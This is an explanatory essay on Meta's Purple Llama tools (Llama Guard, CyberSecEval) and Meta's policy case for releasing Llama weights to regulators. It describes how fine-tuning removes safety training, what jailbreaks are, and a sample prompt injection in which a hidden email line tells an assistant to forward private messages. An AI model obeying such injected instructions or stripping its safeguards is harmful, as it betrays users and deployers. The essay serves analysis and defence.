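# Purple Llama and Meta's policy case for releasing AI model weights

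## Why the release of Llama's weights became a policy dispute in 2023

Purple Llama is a collection of free safety tools and tests for people who build products on language models, which are AI systems that generate text. Meta launched it on 7 December 2023. Meta also makes Llama, a family of language models that outsiders can download and run themselves, and in 2024 it cited the tools to the US government as evidence that it releases Llama responsibly. Meta needed such evidence because, earlier in 2023, the first Llama model had leaked about a week after its announcement, two senators had demanded an explanation, and Meta had then deliberately released the next model to the public.

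### What a developer gives up with the weights

A trained language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training and determine what text the model produces for a given input. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own computers, or change its behaviour by training it further on examples they choose. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, usually under a licence. OpenAI's GPT-4, the main point of comparison in 2023, was closed. OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers, and users sent in their questions over the internet.

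A model's developer trains and releases it, and its deployer runs it, in a product or privately. With a closed model, every request passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can watch for abuse, block an account, or swap in a corrected model overnight. With an open-weight model, requests go to the deployer's computer, so the developer cannot monitor them or block users. The developer can publish a corrected version or take the file off its own website, but it cannot make anyone install the correction or recall copies already downloaded.

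Developers can build safety measures into a model or place them around it. Safety training builds them in by teaching the model itself to refuse harmful requests. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's technical paper on the second generation of models, describes three steps. Researchers first collected hostile prompts, wrote safe answers to them, and trained the model on the pairs. They then trained a separate model to score answers for safety and used its scores as a reward, so that safer answers became more likely. Finally, they put an instruction to act as a safe and responsible assistant before prompts, collected the more careful answers this produced, and trained the model to answer that way without the instruction.

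Safety training changes a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights also gets its protections. But a deployer can change the weights again and remove those protections cheaply. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 while preserving its general abilities.

A deployer-side safeguard sits outside the model. It may be a filter that checks the user's prompt before the model processes it, or the answer before the user receives it. Meta calls this system-level safety. Retraining the model does not affect the filter, but the filter works only if the deployer installs it. A bank with a customer-service chatbot has good reason to install one, since abusive or false answers would embarrass it. A filter cannot prevent harm that the deployer intends. If a fraudster runs the same model at home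 to write scam letters, only the fraudster could turn the filter on.

### The leak and the senators' letter

Meta announced the first model, then spelled LLaMA, on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It said it was releasing the model to help research, because few people outside the large companies could study such models closely, and this held back work on bias, toxic output and misinformation. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the licence ruled out commercial use, and Meta would grant access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories, to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

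Safety at this stage therefore depended on Meta's control over who had the file, which lasted about a week. On 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, a torrent, a link for downloading the file from other users' computers, appeared on the forum 4chan, and other AI communities soon passed it on. Vetting recipients is a weak safeguard for a file that can be copied perfectly, because a single approved person can leak it. Fortune (2023) reported on 8 March that Meta said it would continue its open research releases.

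On 6 June two senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. In their letter, available in full on Blumenthal's website (U.S. Senate, 2023), they granted that open models let a wider community find and fix flaws, and that keeping the technology inside a few firms would entrench those firms. But they objected to this release, writing that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated" and appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk beforehand. They contrasted Meta's thin documentation with what OpenAI had published about GPT-4.

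Some of the evidence in Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley's June 2023 letter to Meta was weak. They reported that LLaMA would write a note posing as someone's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT would refuse. This compared a finished consumer product with a raw model that Meta had offered to researchers as a base for their own work. The senators could document only minor misuse of LLaMA. People had used it to generate profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot they had built on it, after it gave wrong and troubling answers. The senators' more serious examples came from other systems, including the closed ChatGPT, which criminals had already used for malware and phishing.

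The senators' lasting argument was about control. They argued that the operator of a centralised model can respond to abuse as it appears, while an open model, once released, "will always be available to bad actors". This is true even if the release causes no harm in its first months.

They sent Zuckerberg nine questions and asked for answers by 15 June. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of a leak before it released the model, how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria, and what it had done since to track the copies or have them taken down. They also asked what Meta had done in training to prevent answers useful for fraud, self-harm or cybercrime, whether it had considered giving researchers access through its own servers instead of releasing the file, and whether it had a policy on when a model is too capable to publish. The last two questions concerned Meta's use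 of its customers' personal data.

Several people in the field thought the senators were wrong to focus on LLaMA. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that LLaMA could be used for disinformation or spam but was smaller and less capable than the best closed models, and not dramatically larger than open models already available. A research institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had since released a better model with 40 billion parameters, so in his view withholding LLaMA would have changed little. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building open models, said that spammers had cheaper methods. Both were arguing about what policy writers call marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond closed models and existing technology. The argument is good for LLaMA in June 2023 but much weaker for later models, because the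 added risk depends on how capable the released model is, and capability was rising fast.

Meta appears never to have published a reply to the senators. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, though he reaffirmed the company's commitment to open science at a staff meeting that week. A week after the letter, VentureBeat cited a report by The Information that Meta was preparing a commercial version of the model. The closest Meta came to a public answer was in July, when Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, was interviewed for a Washington Post newsletter, *Meta has its own ideas about AI regulation* (Oremus and Nix, 2023). Clegg said that Meta "obviously" had not meant the whole model to become public, but that the burst of experiments after the leak showed the value of openness. He opposed a licensing regime for AI developers and said that neither the first Llama nor the second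 came close to the level of ability that might justify one. This was again a marginal-risk argument, and it left the senators' specific questions about vetting, risk assessment and a threshold for withholding a model unanswered.

### Llama 2 and its terms of use

Meta released Llama 2 the following week, on 18 July, and this time anyone who accepted its terms could download the weights free for research or commercial use. It published each size as a chat model that had gone through safety training and as the underlying pretrained model, which had not. Someone who wanted a Llama model without refusals could therefore download one from Meta instead of removing the safety training from the chat model. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023), a handbook for companies building on Llama 2, recommended that anyone using the pretrained version tune it first to make unsafe output less likely.

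Meta released the models with a licence and a list of forbidden uses, both of which put responsibility on the user. Under the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, Meta supplies the model "as is", without warranties. Users are "solely responsible" for deciding whether their use is appropriate, and they must cover Meta's costs if a third party brings a claim over what they do with the model. The Acceptable Use Policy, which is part of the licence, prohibits terrorism, child exploitation, weapons development, malware, fraud, disinformation, spam and impersonation, among other things. It also requires users to tell their own customers about known dangers of the system.

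Meta may terminate the Llama 2 licence of a user who breaks the rules, and that user must then delete the model. But Meta has to find out first, and since no requests pass through its servers, it depends on tips, for which it set up an email address. It then has to identify the user and, if the user ignores the termination, sue in a California court. Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023) noted the day after the release that the rules could prove hard to enforce once the code was out, especially because people can run Llama 2 on their own devices. Two other clauses protected Meta's business. One barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using Llama 2 without a separate licence, and another barred anyone from using it to improve rival language models. Fortune (2023) found the first clause at odds with the generous tone of the announcement. That clause is also among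 the few terms Meta could easily police, because companies of that size are few and well known, unlike anonymous fraudsters.

In the more constructive document, the Responsible Use Guide, Meta divides product development into four stages: choose a use case, tune the model for it, address risks in inputs and outputs, and give users a way to report problems. The third stage covers the deployer-side safeguards described above. Meta tells product developers, called deployers here, that they "are responsible for assessing risks associated with that use case". There is a technical case for this division of labour, because Meta cannot know in advance what someone is building. A chatbot for doctors, for example, must discuss body parts that a chatbot for a personnel department should probably avoid. Meta's researchers had also found that some measures applied early in a model's development can harm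 its later performance and even its safety.

New America, a Washington think tank broadly friendly to open models, accepted that reasoning in *Responsible Use* (2023) but found the guide inadequate. It wrote that Meta was placing "a huge amount of trust on downstream developers", and that even those with the best intentions might struggle to act on such general advice. It wanted worked examples and clearer pointers to the technical material. More specific help would address this criticism, which concerns deployers who want to use the models responsibly. The guide could do nothing about people who mean harm, since they have no reason to read it.

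Clegg came close to conceding this. "You can't predict or litigate for all downstream uses," he told Axios. He again argued that the model was too weak to matter much. He said the problems testers found when they asked Llama 2 about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons were "very marginal" and easy to mitigate.

The senators were not persuaded. On 25 July, four days after Meta and six other AI companies had made voluntary safety pledges at the White House, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard three expert witnesses, as recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Blumenthal recalled the letter and acknowledged that Llama 2 had come with more documentation of its safety work, but he suspected that business decisions were driving Meta's agenda. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI and a long-standing advocate of open source, told him that a public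 model can be retuned for trolling at very little cost. As an immediate fix, Bengio proposed that governments stop further releases of large pretrained models. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and so competes with Meta, thought the risks of the open models released so far "relatively limited" but worried about models two or three years off, above all their possible use in making biological weapons.

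By the autumn, Meta's written position was that whoever deployed a downloaded model was responsible for keeping it safe. Meta supported this position with a contract it could rarely enforce and a guide that some well-meaning readers found too vague to follow.

### The executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. Section 4.6 told the Secretary of Commerce to consult companies, academics and civil society on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights, and to report back to the president with policy recommendations. It imposed no restriction on open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, handled the consultation. On 31 October Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published an open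 letter from dozens of technologists and researchers who argued that openness makes AI safer and that tight proprietary control could be dangerous.

The order applied to what it called dual-use foundation models. The definition, quoted in the NTIA's Federal Register notice (2024), covers broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that "could be easily modified" to do so. The largest Llama 2 model, at 70 billion parameters, was big enough to qualify, but Clegg had been denying all summer that it posed such a danger. The phrase about modification also made it harder for a developer to rely on safety training as a defense, since the definition included what a model could do after someone had altered it.

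The NTIA invited comments until 27 March 2024 and asked, among many other things, whether there was any reliable way to regain control of weights already in circulation. Meta had no such way for Llama 2. To keep releasing weights without new restrictions, it had to persuade the government that deployers could keep the models safe and that Meta was giving them the means to do so.

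## How Meta tied Purple Llama to its White House commitments (July to December 2023)

On 21 July 2023, three days after releasing Llama 2, Meta joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI in making voluntary promises to the White House. Nick Clegg called them "an important first step", according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. Meta cited the promises twice that year in support of its own record, to the British government in October and at the launch of Purple Llama in December.

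### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. In summary, each company promised to:

1. test its models with its own staff and with outsiders (red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults), looking at biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias;
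2. work towards sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, through a forum or similar body;
3. protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" against hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes, or by adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme;
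5. develop watermarks or other markers that identify AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on each significant new model's abilities, limitations and safety tests;
7. give priority to research on societal risks, which includes empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research and protecting children;
8. build advanced AI that helps with problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats.

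The companies intended these promises to hold until regulation on the same issues came into force. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did or to inform the public about it.

A scope clause narrowed the promises further. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier of July 2023, for which the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples. Llama 2, which Meta had just released, was weaker than these, so on a strict reading the promises on testing, weight security, bounties and reporting did not apply to it. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House moved the threshold to each company's own most advanced model, according to Wang and colleagues.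 Under that wording, a stronger successor to Llama 2 would be covered.

The commitments also barely addressed open-weight release. Commitment 3 concerns weights that a company has not published, so publishing weights does not break it. None of the eight covers what a developer should do about misuse of weights that other people have already downloaded, which had been the senators' main objection in June.

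### Meta's answer to the British government

Before Britain hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in early November 2023, its Technology Secretary asked the leading companies to set out their safety policies. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published on 27 October, lists nine areas for them to address and links to answers from the seven companies that had been at the White House in July.

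In its response, Meta (2023) said it had joined the White House commitments because they reflected "the things that we have been building into our products for years". It reported that employees, contract workers and outside vendors had attacked Llama 2 to test it, and that it had submitted the model to a public exercise at the DEF CON hacker convention in August, where more than 2,500 people probed models from several companies. It repeated Clegg's assurance from the summer that the findings on weapons, now including cyber weapons, were marginal and mitigated, and gave no figures.

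Meta then addressed three of the commitments by number. For commitment 2, on information sharing, it cited the documents it had published with Llama 2: the research paper, the Responsible Use Guide, the licence and a model card, which is a short technical description of a model. The public could learn a good deal from these about how Meta had built Llama 2, but commitment 2 mainly concerns exchanging information with governments and rival companies about new dangers.

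Meta listed four channels for reports from outsiders (commitment 4): one for problems with the model, one for risky output, one for security bugs and an email address for breaches of the licence. It also had a bug bounty programme that covered its language models, which gave outsiders an incentive to report problems. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported in July 2024 that the programme excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Zach Stein-Perlman, the independent researcher Transformer interviewed, thought that such a programme still arguably complied because the commitment was so loosely worded.

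On weight security (commitment 3), Meta promised to treat unreleased frontier weights as core intellectual property. It wrote in the future tense that it "will limit access" to staff who need the weights and "will have in place" a programme to detect insider threats.

Meta's answers were least detailed on the issues specific to open-weight developers. When the British government asked how companies monitor for patterns of misuse after release, Meta answered only "See response above", referring to its answer on reporting channels. On responsible capability scaling, Meta described its past work and its White House pledge but named no capability level at which it would withhold a model. Elsewhere it conceded that "not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences", but it did not say how it would decide which ones were. Blumenthal and Hawley had asked Meta in June whether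 it had a policy on this, and its October answers to the British government still did not provide one.

Meta also told the British government that it continued to invest in its Responsible AI team. David Evan Harris, who worked on that team and on Meta's election-integrity team until 2023, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that neither team still existed (Miller, 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players*).

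### The launch on 7 December

Six weeks after the British government published Meta's answers, the company announced Purple Llama in posts on its AI research site and in its corporate newsroom. The name comes from cybersecurity, where a red team attacks a system, a blue team defends it, and a purple team does both. The first release introduced Llama Guard, a model that classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. It also introduced CyberSecEval, a benchmark that measures how often a language model writes insecure code and how often it complies with requests for help in cyberattacks. Meta named more than a dozen partners, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Nvidia and IBM.

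Meta said it would license the components "permissively" for research and commercial use. It published CyberSecEval under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with almost no conditions. But according to the table of licences in Meta's code repository, Llama Guard came under the Llama 2 Community License, and so carried the same restrictions as Llama 2. That licence bans using the model or "any output or results" from it to improve rival language models. On a plain reading, a company could run Llama Guard as a filter around a rival's chatbot but could not use its verdicts to train that chatbot to be safer.

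In Meta's newsroom, *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* said the tools would "help address risks outlined in the White House commitments", while *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023), on its research site, said they would "help address some risks". Both posts listed metrics for cybersecurity risk, tools to measure how often models suggest insecure code, and tools to make it harder to get malicious code or help with attacks from a model.

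All three examples describe CyberSecEval. Meta introduced its filter, Llama Guard, under a separate heading and justified it by the filtering advice in the Responsible Use Guide, so at the launch it did not connect the filter to the White House. For the benchmark, Meta claimed only to help address risks mentioned in the White House commitments, which a company can do without fulfilling any commitment. It did not say that the tools fulfilled one.

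### How Llama Guard checks a prompt and an answer

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe the filter in *Llama Guard* as a language model that does one job. They took the smallest Llama 2 model (7 billion parameters), because a small model is cheaper for deployers to run, and trained it further on labelled examples.

Each time the deployer's software calls Llama Guard, it sends a single block of text with four parts: an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, a policy, the conversation so far, and the required format for the verdict. The policy is a numbered list of forbidden categories with plain-language descriptions of what is and is not allowed in each. Llama Guard replies with the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, a second line with the codes of the categories violated. The deployer's software can call it once before the chatbot receives the prompt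 and again before the user sees the answer. The deployer decides whether to block the message, log it or ignore the verdict.

An example from the paper shows why the two checks are separate. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer falls under criminal planning. Inan and colleagues thought earlier moderation tools were unsuited to chatbots partly because none distinguished the user's request from the chatbot's reply.

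Meta's sample policy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Deployers can rewrite it, so a pharmacy's chatbot could have a looser rule on drugs. To make Llama Guard follow whatever policy it receives, the researchers sometimes deleted the violated category from a training example and changed the correct verdict to "safe". This flexibility is useful to well-meaning deployers, but it also means the deployer alone determines what the filter catches.

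The training dataset was small. The researchers took opening prompts from a dataset Anthropic had published, had an internal Llama model write both cooperative and refusing answers, and had Meta's in-house red team label each prompt and answer. They used three quarters of the resulting 13,997 labelled pairs for training and kept the rest, about 3,500, for testing.

Meta scored the filter by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe items that the filter flags. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. The area under the curve summarizes performance over all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. A filter that guessed at random would score about the proportion of unsafe items in the test, which was a little under half for Meta's own prompts. The December 2023 results below compare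 the filter with an OpenAI moderation tool and with Perspective, a tool for spotting abusive online comments.

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's tool | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own answers | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation prompts | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat (real conversations with chatbots) | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

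Llama Guard's large lead in the first two rows comes from tests that used the same policy and labellers as its training. The competing tools had other policies, and Perspective has no weapons category, so they scored low partly because they were built to catch different things. On outside data, Llama Guard was about level with OpenAI's tool on OpenAI's own test and modestly ahead on ToxicChat, where every tool did much worse. When the researchers added two to four examples per category to the policy text, Llama Guard's score on OpenAI's test rose to 0.872, slightly above OpenAI's. This was a good result for a free model that anyone could run and adapt.

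Some single-category scores are based on few test prompts. The full dataset had 89 prompts about suicide and self-harm, which leaves about 22 for testing, and 166 about guns and illegal weapons. Inan and colleagues warned that almost all the training data were in English, that the filter could misjudge matters outside its training, and that it might be open to "prompt injection attacks that could alter or bypass its intended use". None of the scores measures how well the filter resists deliberate attempts to fool it.

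### What CyberSecEval measured

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues ran CyberSecEval's two tests on seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT families (*Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, 2023). Code Llama is Meta's version of Llama 2 for programming.

The insecure-code test is based on mistakes that human programmers have made. The researchers wrote a detector with 189 rules covering 50 known kinds of insecure practice in eight programming languages, and ran it over a large body of open-source code. They turned the code around each bad line it found into a test. In one version, the model receives the ten lines before the mistake and continues the code. In the other, a language model first turns the code into a plain instruction, such as a request for a program that reads a certain type of file, and the model under test writes the program. The detector then checks whether the model's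 code contains an insecure practice.

On average, the models produced insecure code in 30 per cent of the tests. The 34-billion-parameter instruction-following version of Code Llama, the best at coding of the Meta models tested, did so in 25 per cent, though more capable models generally did worse than weaker ones. Bhatt and colleagues suspected that models that learn more from their training data also learn more of the insecure coding patterns in it. Because a weak model can also pass by writing useless code, they reported a measure of code quality alongside the security score.

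The 30 per cent figure is a poor guide to ordinary programming because every test comes from a spot where a human wrote insecure code. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 96 per cent of the code the detector flagged was insecure, but it found only 79 per cent of the insecure code. If those error rates held across all the tests, the true average would be about 36 per cent.

To test whether models would help with cyberattacks, the researchers started with sentence fragments written by security professionals. Some fragments gave the speaker a role, such as researcher or security tester, others framed the request, and others named an attack technique from ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods. The researchers combined the fragments and had a Llama model rewrite the results as 1,000 prompts with more varied wording, 100 for each of ten categories of attack. The model under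 test answered each prompt three times. A pattern matcher identified refusals. For each remaining answer, a Llama model described what the answer would mean for an attack, and a Code Llama model classified whether it would help the attacker.

The models complied with 53 per cent of requests on average (the paper also gives the figure as 52 per cent), and Code Llama complied more often than Llama 2. Bhatt and colleagues suggested that Code Llama was better at doing what the prompts asked and had possibly received less safety training. In their discussion, they report that the models refused most often when asked to hide an intruder's presence or run code on a victim's machine, and complied more often with ambiguous requests such as scanning a network. Their numbered list of findings reports the opposite.

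A hand check of 465 answers found the automatic judging fairly accurate, with 94 per cent precision and 84 per cent recall. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such tests, notes that the paper gives no statistic for how closely human labellers agreed, which matters because what counts as helping an attacker is often debatable. Bhatt and colleagues describe the requests as openly malicious, but the fragments they print include "as a security tester" and requests for a "benign" example, and answering those is not obviously wrong. They also did not test whether the answers could be combined into a working attack, so the 53 per cent rate of cooperation does not show how much a real attacker would gain.

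These figures are all for 2023 models, and Meta released two more versions of the benchmark by August 2024. But the two tests already differed in how useful they could be to an open-weight developer. A software company deploying a model wants to avoid insecure code, so it has good reason to consult the results and choose or retrain its model accordingly. Help with a cyberattack, though, may be exactly what a deployer wants. A developer can use the cyberattack test to train a model to refuse more often, but a deployer with the weights can undo that training, as *BadLlama* had shown.

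### The tools against the commitments

The table compares each tool with the eight promises. It does not account for the scope clause, under which Meta had few obligations for Llama 2.

| Commitment | Llama Guard | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test models | Loose. A filter that others may install is not a test of Meta's own models, though it is research on resisting misuse. | Direct for cyberattacks: Meta ran it on Llama 2 and Code Llama, but after their release. Absent for biological weapons, self-replication and bias. |
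| 2. Share information | Loose. Meta published its method and categories, but this is not an exchange about new dangers. | Loose, for the same reason, though a common test can help companies agree on standards. |
| 3. Protect unreleased weights | Absent | Absent |
| 4. Reward outside reports | Absent | Loose. Outsiders can run the tests and find faults, but Meta attached no reward. |
| 5. Mark AI audio and images | Absent | Absent |
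| 6. Report on models | Absent. The paper covers the filter's limits, not those of Llama 2. | Direct for cyber risk, but months after the models' release. |
| 7. Research on risks | Direct. It is published safety research. | Direct, for the same reason. |
| 8. AI for society's problems | Absent | Loose. The promise is to build AI that fights cyber threats, and the benchmark measures how AI might add to them. |

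CyberSecEval is more closely tied to the White House commitments, which is consistent with Meta mentioning the White House only in connection with it. But one of Meta's three examples fits the commitments poorly, because the White House text mentions models that help people find and exploit software weaknesses but not models that write insecure code by accident.

Wang and colleagues later reached a similar view of the tools. They scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the commitments, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. Meta met 20 indicators (67 per cent), against an average of 53 per cent. The researchers credited its safety tools under commitment 7, as a contribution to AI safety research. They did not accept Purple Llama as evidence that Meta had empowered its trust and safety team, because paying people to develop tools for others is different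 from giving staff authority over the company's own risks. Meta scored zero out of three on weight security, partly because it had announced an insider-threat programme without showing that it had set one up. The scores may miss things a company does but does not disclose, and the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the judgements because the commitments are so vague.

In late 2024, the news service MLex asked the signatories of the July 2023 commitments how they were keeping their promises. Meta's answer again included Purple Llama tools, in this case newer versions of Llama Guard and CyberSecEval, Miller reported.

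### The first reception

The trade press mostly relayed Meta's account. SiliconANGLE's *Meta announces Purple Llama initiative to promote responsible and safe generative AI* (2023) presented the project as a way to help developers build models safely. Within days of Meta's announcement, PYMNTS's *Meta Debuts Security Tools in Llama AI Model* described the tools as intended "to address risks outlined in the White House's AI safety commitments", omitting the qualifiers "help" and "some" from Meta's claim.

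Axios' *Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models* (2023) put the launch in the context of government pressure. It reported that the White House had urged companies to do more on safety and had written some requirements into the October executive order, because it worried that chatbots and open models like Llama 2 would lead to dangerous misuse. It also noted that critics thought the Responsible Use Guide was insufficient for managing misuse of an open model after release. "There's no real ground truth," Joseph Spisak, Meta's director of product management for generative AI, told Axios about evaluating language models. He wanted a community that would help standardise evaluation.

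The day after the launch, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) complained in *Announcing Purple Llama* that the materials mentioned prompt injection only once, in the Responsible Use Guide, and described it incorrectly. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will process for someone else, such as a line in an email telling the recipient's AI assistant to forward private messages. The guide described it as an attempt "to circumvent content restrictions", which is closer to a jailbreak, where users try to get forbidden output for themselves. Willison thought defending against prompt injection was far more important than either of CyberSecEval's tests, and guessed that Meta had little to offer because nobody yet knew how to fix it. He did find Llama Guard interesting as an open alternative to OpenAI's moderation service.

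The Llama Guard paper's warning about prompt injection, quoted above, appears in a version dated 13 December, five days after Willison wrote. The warning concerns attacks on the filter itself, so it does not address most of his complaint. That complaint also matters to Meta's policy case. Prompt injection harms deployers and their customers against their will, so it is the type of problem that a safeguard installed by the deployer ought to help with, but Purple Llama offered no defence against it at launch.

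Neither the White House nor any federal agency appears to have commented publicly on Purple Llama when it came out. The nearest thing to official approval came in September 2024, when Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, said that companies had kept their promise to publish test results with major new systems. He was referring to model reports across the industry, not to tools for deployers.

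## How Meta used the tools in its submission to the NTIA (March 2024)

The NTIA opened its consultation on 26 February 2024 with a Federal Register notice that asked nine questions, most of them in several parts. It received 332 written comments (NTIA, 2024). Meta's comment was 48 pages long and mentioned the Purple Llama tools on four of them. On one of those four pages, Meta was answering whether anyone can regain control of model weights after their release, which is the hardest question for a company that publishes them.

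### What the NTIA asked

In Question 2, the NTIA asked how the risks of widely available weights compare with those of weights a company keeps to itself. In sub-questions, it asked whether hostile states or other groups could use open weights to create or worsen threats to infrastructure, public health or democracy, and how such threats compare with those from closed models and from other software and information sources.

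In question 5.b, the NTIA asked which safeguards were effective for keeping weights from getting out, and which were effective for protecting people once weights were widely available. In question 5.d, it asked whether there were ways to regain control of widely available weights or limit their use, and how costly and reliable these methods were.

Meta spent much of its reply on American competitiveness. When the NTIA asked which risks were most severe, Meta answered that the worst would be for the United States to restrict open models while other countries kept investing in them (p. 20). Its safety argument is spread across its answers to several questions.

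### The argument about safety

Put in order, with the page numbers of Meta's submission, the argument runs as follows.

1. Safeguards such as Llama Guard "increase safety at the system level" when combined with Meta's models (p. 3).
2. Public scrutiny improves models and tools. After releasing Llama 2, Meta tracked dozens of bug reports and requests from developers, which led to changes in the next generation of models and to better tools such as Purple Llama (p. 14).
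3. Governments should judge open models by their marginal risk, compared with older technology and with closed models (p. 15).
4. Secrecy is not a dependable safeguard. Closed weights can leak or be stolen, and equally capable open models are available anyway (pp. 4, 11 and 12).
5. Purple Llama is a major step towards standardising safety tools across the industry (p. 32).
6. Developers, deployers and end users need clearly separate responsibilities, and law should concentrate on how people use AI, not on the technology itself (pp. 38 and 44).

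Meta concluded that policy should focus on "the responsible deployment of all models" and not on whether a developer releases the weights (pp. 4 and 12).

Meta states this conclusion on two pages, both times right after arguing that closed weights can leak. That argument is weaker than Meta made it look. A closed model's weights might be stolen one day, but everyone can download an open model's weights, and until a theft happens the closed developer can still block abusive users. Meta's evidence that open models had caught up was that Llama 2 beat GPT-3 on many tests (p. 11), but GPT-3 dated from 2020, and OpenAI had since released the much stronger GPT-4. The danger of theft is also as good a reason to guard all weights better as it is to stop worrying about release.

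Meta told the NTIA that it had first released Llama to researchers and taken in their feedback before moving to a commercial licence (p. 10). It did not mention that the model had leaked from the research programme, which was the most relevant leak.

### What Meta conceded

Meta began its answer to question 2 by acknowledging that safety problems can be harder to fix in open models, because the provider "can't issue patches" as it could for ordinary software (p. 14). It added that criminals who find a flaw in a closed model are unlikely to report it, so the owner has to discover the flaw alone.

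Meta also granted that "a sophisticated and resourced developer" could remove a model's built-in guardrails (p. 16), and linked this danger to publishing the model's code together with its weights. The wording makes the job sound harder than it was. *BadLlama* had shown that it could be done cheaply, and Meta itself offered Llama 2 without safety training.

On question 5.d, Meta said that "determined, well-resourced, and capable actors" could overcome every technical means of regaining control that it knew of (p. 35). This also understates the problem, because nobody needs determination or resources to keep a copy of Llama 2 on a home computer.

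Meta said that it instead assesses and reduces risks before release, then relies on outsiders to help find problems afterward. It uses what they find to improve later models and its Purple Llama tools. As a substitute for control over released weights, Meta can quickly offer these tools to developers "as a part of the systems they operate" (p. 35).

The tools help deployers who want to be safe. A company that built a chatbot on Llama 2 in 2023 can add a newer version of Llama Guard without retraining anything, which is the closest thing to a patch that an open-weight developer can offer. But the NTIA had asked about control over weights that other people have, and the tools don't give Meta that control.

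Meta's answer to question 5.b, on safeguards, does not mention Purple Llama, though a reader would most expect to find it there. The answer is mainly about keeping weights secure before a planned release, through access controls and insider-threat detection (p. 34). In its October 2023 answers to the British government, Meta had promised to set up an insider-threat programme, and it now wrote that it had one (p. 36). The question also covered safeguards after release, for which Meta cited three research projects, one of them on watermarking generated text, and acknowledged that the results "do not yet transfer to product use cases". It then referred the NTIA to its answer on evaluations, which describes Purple Llama.

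Meta made a further concession in its answer on privacy. It wrote that closed models have an advantage because their providers can classify prompts and so spot attempts to extract personal information, but added that such system-level techniques have "yet to be made resilient to repeated attacks or jailbreaks" (p. 18). Llama Guard is a prompt classifier, and Meta had said in its introduction (p. 3) that it raises safety at the system level. Both statements can be true, since a filter that determined attackers can beat still stops careless ones. But Meta did not name Llama Guard when it described the limitation.

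### What the argument assumes about deployers

Meta's submission describes the tools most fully on page 32. Meta called CyberSecEval the most extensive cybersecurity safety benchmark to date. It said it had used the benchmark on Code Llama before release, which gave "good-faith actors" one of the safest coding assistants available. But Meta published CyberSecEval in December 2023, months after releasing the Code Llama models that CyberSecEval reported on. Meta may have meant earlier internal use or a later version of Code Llama.

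As the phrase "good-faith actors" suggests, the tools can help people who want to deploy a model responsibly. Llama Guard can help a bank block a customer who asks its chatbot for help with a scam, but it cannot stop that customer from running Llama at home without it.

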